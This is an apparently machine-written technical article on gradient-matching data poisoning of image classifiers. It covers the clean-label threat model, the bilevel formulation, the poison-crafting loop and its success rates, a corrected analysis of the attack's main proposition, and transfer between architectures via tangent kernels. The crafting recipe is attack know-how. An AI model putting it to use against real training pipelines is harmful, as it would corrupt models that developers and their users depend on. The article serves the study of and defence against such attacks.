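# Gradient alignment and the transfer of gradient-matching poisons between neural networks

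## Data poisoning, surrogate networks and victim networks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker has no access to the finished model. Instead, they place altered examples where a developer will collect them, for instance among images scraped from the web, and the developer trains a model on them with the rest of the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower a model's accuracy in general, from targeted attacks, which change its output on particular inputs. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because accuracy on held-out test images stays about the same.

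In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added the restriction that the attacker does not control the labels and that every altered image must look correctly labelled to an expert. They called such attacks clean-label. Without this restriction the problem is easy, because an attacker could add the chosen test image to the training set under a false label and let the network memorise it. Clean-label poisoning differs from evasion attacks, which alter the input at test time, and from backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger pattern in the training data and need the same pattern in the test input.

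### The otter and the Labradors

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the gradient-matching attack, gives an example using ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker picks a photograph of an otter that is not in the training set and wants future classifiers to label it "Labrador retriever". They slightly change the pixels of training photographs of Labradors, which still look like Labradors to a person and are still correctly labelled. A developer then trains a new network on the whole collection, including the changed photographs, and the network labels the unchanged otter photograph as a Labrador.

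The otter photograph is the target, "Labrador retriever" is the adversarial label, and the altered Labradors are the poisons. To work out which pixels to change, the attacker needs a network to compute on, called the surrogate. Here it is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier whose weights anyone can download. The victim is the network that the developer trains later. The attack succeeds on a given victim only if that network gives the target the adversarial label, not just any wrong label.

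One of two limits on the attacker is the budget, the share of training examples they may alter. Here it is 0.1%, or more than 1,000 images. Huang, Geiping and colleagues point out in *MetaPoison* that with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class makes up only 0.1% of the data, so this budget is enough to alter roughly every image in one class, such as Labradors. Percentage budgets are also hard to compare between datasets, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage still depends strongly on the size of the dataset, as Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* On CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a budget of 1% means 500 poisons.

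The epsilon bound, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the otter case uses ε = 8, about 3% of the range. Some earlier attacks called "clean-label" had looser limits or none. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that one of these attacks made unrecognisable. When they held four such attacks to ε = 8, all became less effective.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as what they may change. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses the common terms for this. In a gray-box setting, the attacker knows the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but nothing else about the network. In a black-box setting, they do not know the architecture either. The otter case is gray-box because the attacker knows that the victim will be a ResNet-18, but not its random starting weights, the order in which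 it will see the images, or the random crops and flips applied to them during training. The setting favors the attacker in one respect, because the surrogate's public weights come from training on clean ImageNet, so surrogate and victim share nearly all their training data.

The victim trains from scratch, which means that all its weights start at random values and all of them change during training. Many earlier attacks targeted transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an already trained network to a new task, either by retraining only the last layer or by adjusting every layer a little. From-scratch training is harder to poison because the attacker cannot know in advance how the victim will represent an image.

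### Gradients, training steps and cosine similarity

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, written as θ. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million of them. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the output does not match the label and near zero when it does. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label.

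The parameter gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is a list as long as θ itself. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding weight rose slightly and the others stayed put. Taken as a whole, the list is a direction in the space of all possible weights, the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

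$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

The step size α is a small positive number. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a small random batch, often of 128 images, so the batch gradient is the average of the images' gradients. A poison affects the victim through this average. The attacker cannot edit the victim's weights, but can change an image's pixels, which changes its contribution to the gradient of every batch that includes it.

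To compare two gradients one needs a measure of whether they point the same way. Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up) by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients lies between −1 and 1. With just two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine 1 because they differ only in length, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have cosine 0 because they are perpendicular, and (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have cosine −1 because they point in opposite directions. With 11 million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.1 is far larger than chance would typically produce.

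The adversarial loss is the loss on the target when it carries the adversarial label. The gradient that matters most to the attacker is the adversarial gradient, which is the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. A small enough step against it moves the network toward labeling the otter a Labrador. The developer never computes this gradient, because the otter photograph is not in the training set under that label, so the attacker has to produce its effect with training images of Labradors.

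### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Written out, the attacker's task has one optimisation inside another. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the N training images and their labels, $\Delta_i$ the change to image i, F the network, $x^t$ the target and $y^{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial label. For a single target, Geiping and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

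where no pixel change may exceed ε and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the budget. The right-hand part is the inner level: the developer trains on the poisoned data, and training sets the weights. The left-hand part is the outer level, at which the attacker chooses the changes so that the resulting weights give a low adversarial loss. The attacker therefore controls the weights only through the whole of somebody else's training run. Goldblum and colleagues treat most other poisoning methods as heuristics for this one problem, and a later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), keeps the same framing.

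An exact approach works for simple models, but it breaks down for deep networks because it requires computing how the trained weights would change if a poison changed slightly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to compute this derivative. One is to solve for it directly, using the fact that the training gradient is zero at an exact minimum. For a network with p weights, this requires a p-by-p table of second derivatives, with memory that grows with p² and time that grows with p³. The paper's test network had about 450,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, yet its table would hold about 200 billion entries. Other methods avoid building the table, but they still assume that training has reached an exact minimum, and developers stop training deep networks well before that.

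The other option is to treat training as one long computation and differentiate backwards through every step. A naive implementation has to store the weights from each step. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the storage by running gradient descent in reverse, and they cut the run short to save time. Ten of their poisons among 1,000 images of handwritten digits raised a deep network's error only slightly, while the same number raised the error of a much simpler classifier from 2% to 4.3%. A general shortcut is unlikely, because two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites this result from 1991.

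An attacker also probably would not want the exact solution for one training run, because the victim's starting weights and batch order are random and unknown to the attacker. Huang and colleagues argue that poisons should work across many possible runs, and that using an exact gradient for a single run overfits the poisons to that run.

### Feature collision

The best-known heuristic drops the inner level. A classifier's next-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer reads off a class. Poison Frogs, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, starts from an image b of the class that the attacker wants the target to receive, and looks for an image x that stays close to b in pixels while its features f(x) approach those of the target t:

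$$\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

If the developer retrains only the last layer, the boundary between the classes must rotate to put the poison on its labelled side, which moves the target to that side too. A single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials on a dog-against-fish task. When all layers could change, a single poison failed because the early layers adjusted, returning the poison's features to those of its own class while the target stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach a success rate of roughly 60%, and even those victims started from pretrained weights.

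Later variants use several poisons and several surrogates. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) surrounds the target's features with those of the poisons. Bullseye Polytope, by Aghakhani and colleagues, places the average of the poisons' features on the target, which keeps the target well inside the surrounded region. These methods mostly do badly when the victim is trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues tested the Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope objectives in their own set-up on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and ε = 16. Against a ResNet-18, Poison Frogs succeeded 1.25% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 3.75%. But on TinyImageNet, a larger benchmark, Aghakhani and colleagues cite a from-scratch success rate of 44% for Bullseye Polytope, 12 percentage points above gradient matching.

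### Unrolled training steps

MetaPoison shortens the inner level to two training steps. Huang and colleagues simulate these steps from the surrogate's current weights on data that includes the poisons, measure the adversarial loss at the resulting weights, and differentiate back through both steps to find how the poisons should change. Because two steps are a poor approximation of a whole training run, they repeat the calculation over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and average the results. Between updates, every surrogate trains a little further, and one that reaches the end restarts from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to work throughout training and from many different initial weights. MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch.

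MetaPoison requires a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues put it at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary training, with 8,640 for crafting the poisons and 253 for preparing the surrogates. The second figure should be 276, but the difference hardly affects the total. Huang and colleagues report about 6 GPU-hours for 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, which is manageable. On ImageNet, however, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days, compared with less than four GPU-hours for their own attack.

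### One set of weights

Gradient matching needs much less compute because it doesn't simulate training steps or use many surrogates. The attacker takes one trained surrogate, holds its weights θ fixed, and adjusts the Labrador images until their summed gradient points in nearly the same direction as the adversarial gradient.

The victim may never come near that θ, because it starts from different random weights and moves at every step. In Geiping and colleagues' training set-up of 40 epochs with batches of 128, a victim takes about 15,600 steps on CIFAR-10 and more than 300,000 on ImageNet. The argument for the attack requires the gradients to stay aligned along nearly all of that path, which Geiping and colleagues call their strongest assumption. Huang and colleagues had already found evidence against it. Their poisons made on a single surrogate overfit to its weights at that epoch and failed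 to steer freshly initialised networks. MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates for this reason, although gradient matching often succeeds with one.

Some of the poisons also mislead victims whose architecture differs from the surrogate's, which is even more surprising. Muñoz-González and colleagues noted in 2017 that the surrogate's parameter vector may then belong to a different vector space from the victim's. The two networks' gradients can be lists of different lengths whose entries do not correspond, in which case the cosine between them is undefined.

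## How gradient matching works and why it lowers the adversarial loss

Gradient matching avoids the problem of undefined cosines, because it compares gradients only within one network. At a given θ, the attacker would like the average gradient of the P poisons to equal the adversarial gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

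Geiping and colleagues want the poisons' gradient to match the adversarial gradient at every θ that the victim passes through. Each training step that lowered the loss on the poisons would then also lower the adversarial loss. Copies of the target under the adversarial label would match exactly, at every θ and in every network, but the epsilon bound rules them out. The attacker must instead use images that still look like Labradors and only approximate the otter's gradient.

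### The objective

Geiping and colleagues gave up on matching the size of the adversarial gradient, because gradient sizes change dramatically over a training run and no fixed set of images could keep up. The mismatch is probably large on a trained surrogate in any case. The surrogate already classifies the Labradors correctly, so their gradients are small, while the otter with a Labrador label has a high loss and usually a large gradient. The attacker therefore matches only the direction. Writing $a$ for the adversarial gradient and $s$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients, both at θ, they minimise the matching loss

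$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle a,\,s\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|s\|}$$

The cosine itself, $1-\mathcal{B}$, is the poison-target alignment, so a matching loss of 0 means perfect alignment.

Only the pixels of the poisons change, while the surrogate's weights, the target and all labels stay fixed. The attacker first picks P random training images that already have the adversarial label and adds random perturbations within the epsilon bound. They then repeat the following step 250 times:

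1. Shift, crop and possibly flip each poison at random, as a developer's training code would.
2. Compute the poisons' gradients on the surrogate, and from them the matching loss.
3. Differentiate the matching loss with respect to the pixels and move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the epsilon bound back to its edge.

The attacker runs the procedure eight times from different random perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest matching loss. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and ε = 16, applying the random shifts and flips while making the poisons raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% against victims that used such augmentation.

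This calculation does not use clean images, so the attack takes little compute and the attacker needs only the poisoned images and a trained surrogate. But the victim does train on the clean images, so the argument for why the attack works must account for them.

### What one training step does to the adversarial loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, clean images included, and let $a$ now be the adversarial gradient at the victim's current weights. A training step moves the weights by $-\alpha g$. If $\alpha$ is tiny, the adversarial loss changes by about $-\alpha\langle a,g\rangle$, so it falls when the angle $\gamma$ between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees and rises when the angle is greater. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to a benign problem, training a network on a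 main task with the help of a second task. It uses the second task's gradient only while its cosine with the main task's gradient is not negative.

Real training steps are not tiny, so the argument needs a limit on how fast the adversarial gradient can turn. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d never changes $a$ by more than L times d. The descent lemma, a standard result in optimisation, then gives

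$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma+\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\|g\|^2$$

The middle term on the right is the drop that the slope predicts. The last term is the most that curvature can take back. Since the drop grows with α and the curvature term with α², the drop wins for small enough steps, provided that the cosine is positive. Rearranging shows how small is small enough:

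$$\alpha L\;<\;2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

A cosine of 0.01 is therefore enough to lower the adversarial loss, but the longest step guaranteed to lower it is only a hundredth as long as at a cosine of 1.

### Proposition 1 and its step-size condition

The main theoretical result of Geiping and colleagues, their Proposition 1, makes two claims. The first is the one-step result above, but the printed condition on the step size is

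$$\alpha_k L\;<\;\beta\,(1-\mathcal{B})\,\frac{\|g_k\|}{\|a_k\|}\qquad\text{for some fixed }\beta<1$$

with k counting the training steps. The ratio of norms is upside down. The proof in the paper's appendix arrives at $\|a_k\|/\|g_k\|$, as the derivation above does. (The proof also leaves out the factor ½ in the descent lemma, which is harmless and makes the condition twice as strict as it needs to be.)

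An example with a single weight w shows that the printed version is wrong. Suppose the adversarial loss is w²/2, so L = 1, and the training loss is (w + 9.9)²/2. At w = 0.1, the adversarial gradient is 0.1, the training gradient is 10, and their cosine is 1. The printed condition allows any step size below 100β. A step size of 0.5 moves w to −4.9, which lowers the training loss from 50 to 12.5 but raises the adversarial loss from 0.005 to about 12. The condition derived from the descent lemma requires a step size below 0.02. At exactly 0.02, w moves to −0.1 and the adversarial loss is unchanged, so the limit is exact in this case.

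With the proof's stricter constant, the proposition should read

$$\alpha_k L\;<\;\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}$$

The correction helps the attacker late in training. By then the victim has nearly fitted its data, so $\|g_k\|$ is small, while $\|a_k\|$ stays large as long as the victim confidently labels the target as an otter. This makes the corrected condition easy to meet, whereas the printed one would be hard to meet.

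Even the corrected version only loosely describes a real victim. It covers plain gradient descent on the full training loss, while the victims in the experiments used random batches, momentum (which mixes in gradients from earlier steps) and weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero). L is also unknown for deep networks. To evaluate their bound during a training run, Geiping and colleagues set αL to 1, arguing that gradient descent converges only below that value. But that argument concerns the curvature of the training loss, while the L in the proposition is a property of the adversarial loss.

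### Training can stop before the attack has succeeded

The proposition's second, stronger claim is that the adversarial gradient tends to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards. Geiping and colleagues take this to mean that the victim converges to a stationary point of the adversarial loss, where that loss is flat.

Another example with one weight shows that this does not follow. Let the training loss be w²/2 and the adversarial loss (w + 1)²/2, and start at w = 1. The gradients are w and w + 1. Both are positive whenever w is positive, so their cosine is 1. With a fixed step size α between 0 and 1, each step multiplies w by 1 − α, so w approaches 0 without reaching it. For β close enough to 1, the corrected step-size condition holds throughout, because (w + 1)/w is never less than 2. The adversarial loss falls from 2 towards 0.5, although its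 minimum is 0, at w = −1, and the adversarial gradient tends to 1. The claim also fails under the printed condition, which likewise keeps w above 0 and the adversarial gradient above 1.

The proof mistakenly substitutes the upper limit on the step size α into the descent inequality, as if every step attained that limit. This gives a guaranteed drop proportional to $\|a_k\|^2$ at each step. A loss that is bounded below can only fall by a finite total amount, so $\|a_k\|$ would have to tend to zero. For smaller steps, however, the guaranteed drop is proportional to $\alpha_k\|a_k\|\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k$, which also vanishes when the training gradient does. To attain the limit in the example, the developer would have to increase the step size without bound as w approached 0. With a fixed step size, the argument establishes only that the product $\|a_k\|\|g_k\|$ tends to zero. Either the adversarial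 loss or the training loss becomes flat, and training normally ends with a flat training loss when the network is large enough to fit its training data.

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar pair of losses, (θ − 10)² for the main task and θ² for the auxiliary one. The cosine of the gradients is 1 at θ = −20 and −1 at θ = 5. Minimising only the auxiliary loss from θ = −20 leads to θ = 0, where the main loss is still 100. They prove that their method converges on the main task, using the fact that every update includes the main gradient. A poisoned victim's updates do not include the adversarial gradient, so the proof does not apply to them. Du and colleagues also warn that gradient similarity is local, so it does not support global conclusions about learning.

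The adversarial loss can also fall without changing the label. If it drops from 10 to 3, the network's probability for "Labrador retriever" rises from 0.005% to 5%, and the network most likely still classifies the otter as an otter. How far the loss has to fall depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, with a separate attack for each of the nine other classes and a 1% budget. They trained eight victims per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%. About 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded on all eight victims, while 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them.

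Part of this spread seems to reflect how consistently clean networks classify the target correctly during training. The average success rate was 47% for airplanes that clean networks classified correctly throughout training and 94% for those they classified correctly least often. But these groups are the two extremes, and over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between this measure and attack success was only −0.14.

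Xu and colleagues also measured how far a clean network has to move before it gives the target the adversarial label, a distance that poison-target alignment does not measure. They took one step against the adversarial gradient and recorded the smallest step size that changed the target's label to the adversarial one. For each of the ten target classes, they compared the adversarial labels with the highest and lowest success rates. The label with the lowest success rate needed the larger step in eight of the ten classes.

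### Poisons and clean data together

The one-step result requires a positive cosine between the adversarial gradient and the whole training gradient, but the attacker optimises the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the poisons' gradient alone. Geiping and colleagues use $1-\mathcal{B}$ for both. They define it over the P poisons, but in their theoretical section they treat it as the cosine with the gradient of the normal training loss. The slides of their 2021 conference talk have the same ambiguity, because the matching condition there has a sum over all N training images.

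The two quantities can be far apart. If p is the budget, $g_c$ the average gradient of the clean images and $g_p$ that of the poisons, then the training gradient is $g=(1-p)\,g_c+p\,g_p$, and

$$\langle a,g\rangle=(1-p)\,\|a\|\,\|g_c\|\cos(a,g_c)\;+\;p\,\|a\|\,\|g_p\|\cos(a,g_p)$$

For small steps, the adversarial loss falls only if this sum is positive. The first term is usually negative, because training on clean images of otters and Labradors teaches the network to tell the two apart. Geiping and colleagues found a negative cosine for most of the training of an unpoisoned network. The second term must outweigh the first even though p is very small.

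The margin can be narrow, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the adversarial gradient has norm 1, and the data is 99% clean images and 1% poisons. If the clean images' average gradient has norm 0.5 and a cosine of −0.02 with the adversarial gradient, they contribute 0.99 × 0.5 × (−0.02) = −0.0099.

| Norm of the poisons' average gradient | Poison-target alignment | Poisons' contribution | Sum with clean data | Adversarial loss |
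|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.0120 | +0.0021 | falls |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.0080 | −0.0019 | rises |
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.0060 | −0.0039 | rises |

With a norm of 2, the sign changes at a poison-target alignment of 0.495. Suppose the alignment is 0.6 on the surrogate and 0.4 on a victim. The victim's alignment is still two thirds of the surrogate's, and the poison gradient still points broadly in the right direction, but the attack no longer works at that step. On the surrogate, where the attack does work, the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the whole training gradient is only about 0.004. An attack can therefore work with a tiny batch alignment and fail despite a high poison-target alignment.

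The third row shows how the length of the poisons' gradient matters. This length affects the victim's training step but not the matching loss. If it halves, perhaps because the victim has begun to fit the poisons, the required alignment doubles to 0.99. Halving the budget has practically the same effect.

### How many poisons are enough

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, turned the split between clean data and poisons into a formula for the budget. Their victims are networks meant to strip attributes such as sex or age out of personal data, and their attack uses gradient matching to put the information back. In the notation used here, with batches of n examples, their theorem asks for a poisoned share of at least

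$$\frac{P}{N}\;\ge\;c+\frac{\alpha L\sigma^2}{2n\|a\|^2}+\frac{\alpha L}{2}$$

where c is a small constant such as 0.0001. The theorem assumes that the victim is already well trained, so that the gradients of clean examples are random noise with mean zero and size at most σ. It also assumes that each poison's gradient equals the adversarial gradient, in length as well as direction, plus noise of the same kind. The expected batch gradient is then $(P/N)\,a$, and the formula follows from the descent lemma.

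The proof shows that this many poisons are sufficient for the expected loss to fall, although Liu and colleagues present the number as the minimum an attack needs. Fewer might be enough, especially since the last term comes from a generous estimate that treats the whole batch as poisons. The formula predicts that larger batches make the attack easier, because the noise averages out.

The result depends on the assumption about clean data. If clean gradients average to zero, the required share shrinks to c as the step size shrinks, and almost any budget is enough if training takes small enough steps for long enough. In the invented example, where clean data have a cosine of −0.02, a smaller step size does not help the attacker, because it scales the clean and poisoned contributions equally and the sign of their sum stays the same. It is plausible that clean gradients average to zero in a network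 that has finished training on clean data, but much less plausible in a victim network that starts from random weights and has not yet learned the classes.

Xu and colleagues also use a lower bound, taken from earlier work, on the budget an attack needs to reach a particular set of weights. For training to settle at weights that mislabel the target, there must be enough poisons for their gradients to cancel those of the clean data at those weights. Xu and colleagues computed this minimum share of poisons for the weights that a clean network reaches after the single label-changing step described above. Averaged over targets, for the easiest and the hardest adversarial label of each CIFAR-10 class, the minimum was between 0.04% and 0.34%. A 1% budget is well above this, yet average success in the same groups ranged from 57% to 99%. The bound also applies only to the weights they tried, and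 other weights that mislabel the target might need fewer poisons.

The number of poisons can overstate how many contribute to an attack. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched 500 gradient-matching poisons for CIFAR-10 for the smallest subset responsible for the attack's success on a victim trained from scratch. It contained about 8% of them, or 40 images. The attack still worked when the other 460 were removed, but failed when these 40 were. They argue that most randomly chosen images cannot be perturbed to match the target's gradient within the epsilon bound, because the gradient has many dimensions and the pixels can change only slightly.

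The matching loss can hide such differences because it depends only on the sum of the poison gradients. Suppose that 500 poison gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.05 with the adversarial gradient, and that their remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. Those parts largely cancel when added, so the sum has a cosine of about 0.75 with the adversarial gradient. The victim never takes a step on that sum, because it trains on small batches. At a 1% budget, a random batch of 128 images contains 1.3 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. At the 0.1% budget of the otter case, about 88% contain none. The poisons' contributions still add up over many small steps, but the victim also trains on clean images between poisons, which changes its weights.

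## How alignment can be compared between different architectures

Whether the poisons work depends on the victim's gradients, which the attacker never sees. Even with access to them, the attacker could not use a cosine to compare them with the surrogate's if the architectures differ, because the gradients generally have different lengths. A MobileNet-V2 has about 3.5 million parameters, while a ResNet-18 has 11 million. Padding the shorter gradient with zeros would not make the cosine meaningful, because the thousandth weight of one network does not correspond to the thousandth weight of the other.

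The cosine between the gradients of two networks can be computed if they have the same architecture, but it means little. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and the gradient is 3 for a weight in one unit and 0 for the corresponding weight in the other. Swapping the units along with all their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged but turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the cosine between these is 0. Networks that start from different random weights need not have their units in the same order. In *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) therefore look for a measure of similarity that stays the same when hidden units change places.

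Swapping units within a network doesn't change its poison-target alignment, because the swap reorders the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient in the same way. Each network has its own poison-target alignment, and these values can be compared between networks. Alignment transfers if poisons with high alignment on the surrogate also have high alignment on the victim.

### Three cosines called "gradient alignment"

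Papers on attacks use the phrase "gradient alignment" for three different cosines.

| Quantity | Networks involved | Gradient with respect to | Vectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-target alignment | one | parameters | summed gradient of the poisons; adversarial gradient |
| Batch alignment | one | parameters | gradient of a whole training batch; adversarial gradient |
| Input-gradient alignment | two | pixels of one input | surrogate's gradient; victim's gradient |

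Input-gradient alignment can be computed for any two image classifiers, because both take the same pixels as input. It is the usual measure in research on evasion attacks.

### Residuals and the tangent kernel

Poison-target alignment can be rewritten so that the number of parameters drops out. A classifier with C classes computes C scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of the logits for image x, with one row per class and one column per weight. For the usual loss, the derivative with respect to the logits is the residual, $r = p - e_y$, where p lists the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. If a network gives the otter photograph 90% for "otter" and 10% for "Labrador retriever", its residual under the Labrador label is +0.9 at otter and −0.9 at Labrador. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is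 $J(x)^\top r$, so the inner product of the loss gradients of two images x and x′ is

$$\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x',y')\rangle \;=\; r^\top J(x)\,J(x')^\top r' \;=\; r^\top K(x,x')\,r'$$

The middle factor K(x, x′) is the tangent kernel. Each of its entries is the inner product of two logits' parameter gradients, so it has C rows and C columns however many weights the network has. For CIFAR-10 it is a 10-by-10 table for each pair of images, in a ResNet and a MobileNet alike. With t for the target image and $x_1,\dots,x_P$ for the poisons, the poison-target alignment is

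$$\frac{\sum_i r_t^\top K(t,x_i)\,r_i}{\sqrt{r_t^\top K(t,t)\,r_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} r_i^\top K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j}}$$

Two conditions are together sufficient for the victim's alignment to equal the surrogate's:

- **Similar kernels.** For every pair of images among the target and the poisons, the victim's kernel equals the surrogate's, up to one positive factor common to all pairs. This factor cancels.
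- **Similar residuals.** The target's residual has the same direction in both networks, and the poisons' residuals agree up to one common positive factor.

If both hold approximately, the alignments agree approximately. Neither is necessary, since differences in the kernels and the residuals could cancel.

A copy of the target with the attacker's label has an alignment of 1 in every network where its gradient is not zero, because its kernel and residual are the target's own, which makes the formula's numerator equal to its denominator. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single poison and no epsilon bound would arrive back at this copy. The attacker would then be recovering an image from the direction of its gradient, which earlier work had already done in federated learning, where users send gradients instead of their data.

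Small differences between kernels can matter a great deal for bounded poisons, because there are many poisons and each contributes little. In the earlier invented example, 500 poison gradients each had a cosine of only 0.05 with the target, but their combined alignment was 0.75 because their other parts were perpendicular to one another. If each cosine is still 0.05 on a victim but the other parts have a cosine of 0.01 with one another, those parts partly add up and the alignment falls to 0.42. Halving each poison's cosine with the target to 0.025, while keeping the other parts perpendicular, lowers the alignment less, to 0.49. Alignment therefore depends on the kernel between each pair of poisons, of which there are almost 125,000, as well as the kernel between each poison and the target.

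### The last layer with a single poison

The formula becomes very simple for the weights of the last layer. Let f(x) be the features that enter this layer, and leave out bias terms. The gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is then the product $r\,f(x)^\top$, a table with one row per class and one column per feature. For a single poison x, the cosine splits into two factors:

$$\cos = \cos\big(f(t),f(x)\big)\cdot\cos\big(r_t,r_x\big)$$

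The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Feature cosine | Residual cosine | Last-layer alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The residual cosines could arise as follows. Both networks assign the target a probability near 1 of being an otter, so its residual is positive at otter and equally negative at Labrador. For the poison, the surrogate assigns most of the probability to Labrador and the rest to otter, which gives a residual in the same direction and a cosine of 1. The victim also assigns most of the probability to Labrador, but the rest to golden retriever. Its residuals for the target and the poison then overlap only at Labrador, and their cosine is 0.5.

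This is the lowest value possible. Poison and target carry the same label, so both residuals are negative at that label and never negative elsewhere, which keeps their cosine at 0.5 or above. Different residuals can therefore at most halve the last-layer alignment of a single poison, and any larger drop has to come from the features. In a ResNet the features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the feature cosine cannot be negative either. By contrast, a clean otter photograph that the network takes for an otter or possibly a Labrador has, under its correct label, a residual opposite to the target's, so the resulting update to the last layer raises the adversarial loss.

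The feature-collision attack Poison Frogs pushes only the feature cosine on the surrogate towards 1, whereas gradient matching includes the gradients of all layers. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) shows that the earlier layers of a fully connected network have a similar product form. For a network with one output, each weight matrix contributes a product of two inner products to the tangent kernel. One is between the two images' activations entering the layer, and the other is between their gradients arriving from the output side. Tang and colleagues use such a product to compare whole networks, multiplying a table of feature similarities by a table of gradient similarities.

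If two inputs have the same gradient in a network, the network must process them in nearly the same way. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2019) measures how similarly a network treats two inputs by the cosine between the parameter gradients of its output. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) explains the intuition that inputs are similar if a weight change that alters the output for one also alters it for the other. Charpiat and colleagues proved that, in a network with a single output and an ordinary last layer, equal gradients imply equal outputs. If no two connections share a weight, equal gradients also imply that all useful units have equal activities.

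Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, so the result about activities does not cover them. Gradient matching also requires less than equality, since only the direction of the poisons' summed gradient has to match. For transfer, the more important limit is that both theorems concern two inputs in one network. The surrogate could represent two images almost identically while the victim represents them quite differently.

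### Tangent kernels in the infinite-width limit

Theory gives the clearest answer for very wide networks, which have many units in each layer, or many channels in each convolutional layer. Yang proved that the tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network converges to a fixed limit as the widths grow. Two very wide networks of the same architecture therefore start with almost the same kernel, whatever their random weights. The proof covers most common components, including convolutions, skip connections, batch normalisation and attention. Yang also calculated the limits for three kinds of network, including a transformer, and they agreed with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192 with 100 random seeds.

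When the last layer's weights are independent, the same calculation gives every class the same kernel, k(x, x′), and makes the entries between different classes vanish. For a single poison, the alignment over all the weights then has the same form as in the last-layer example:

$$\cos=\frac{k(t,x)}{\sqrt{k(t,t)\,k(x,x)}}\cdot\cos(r_t,r_x)$$

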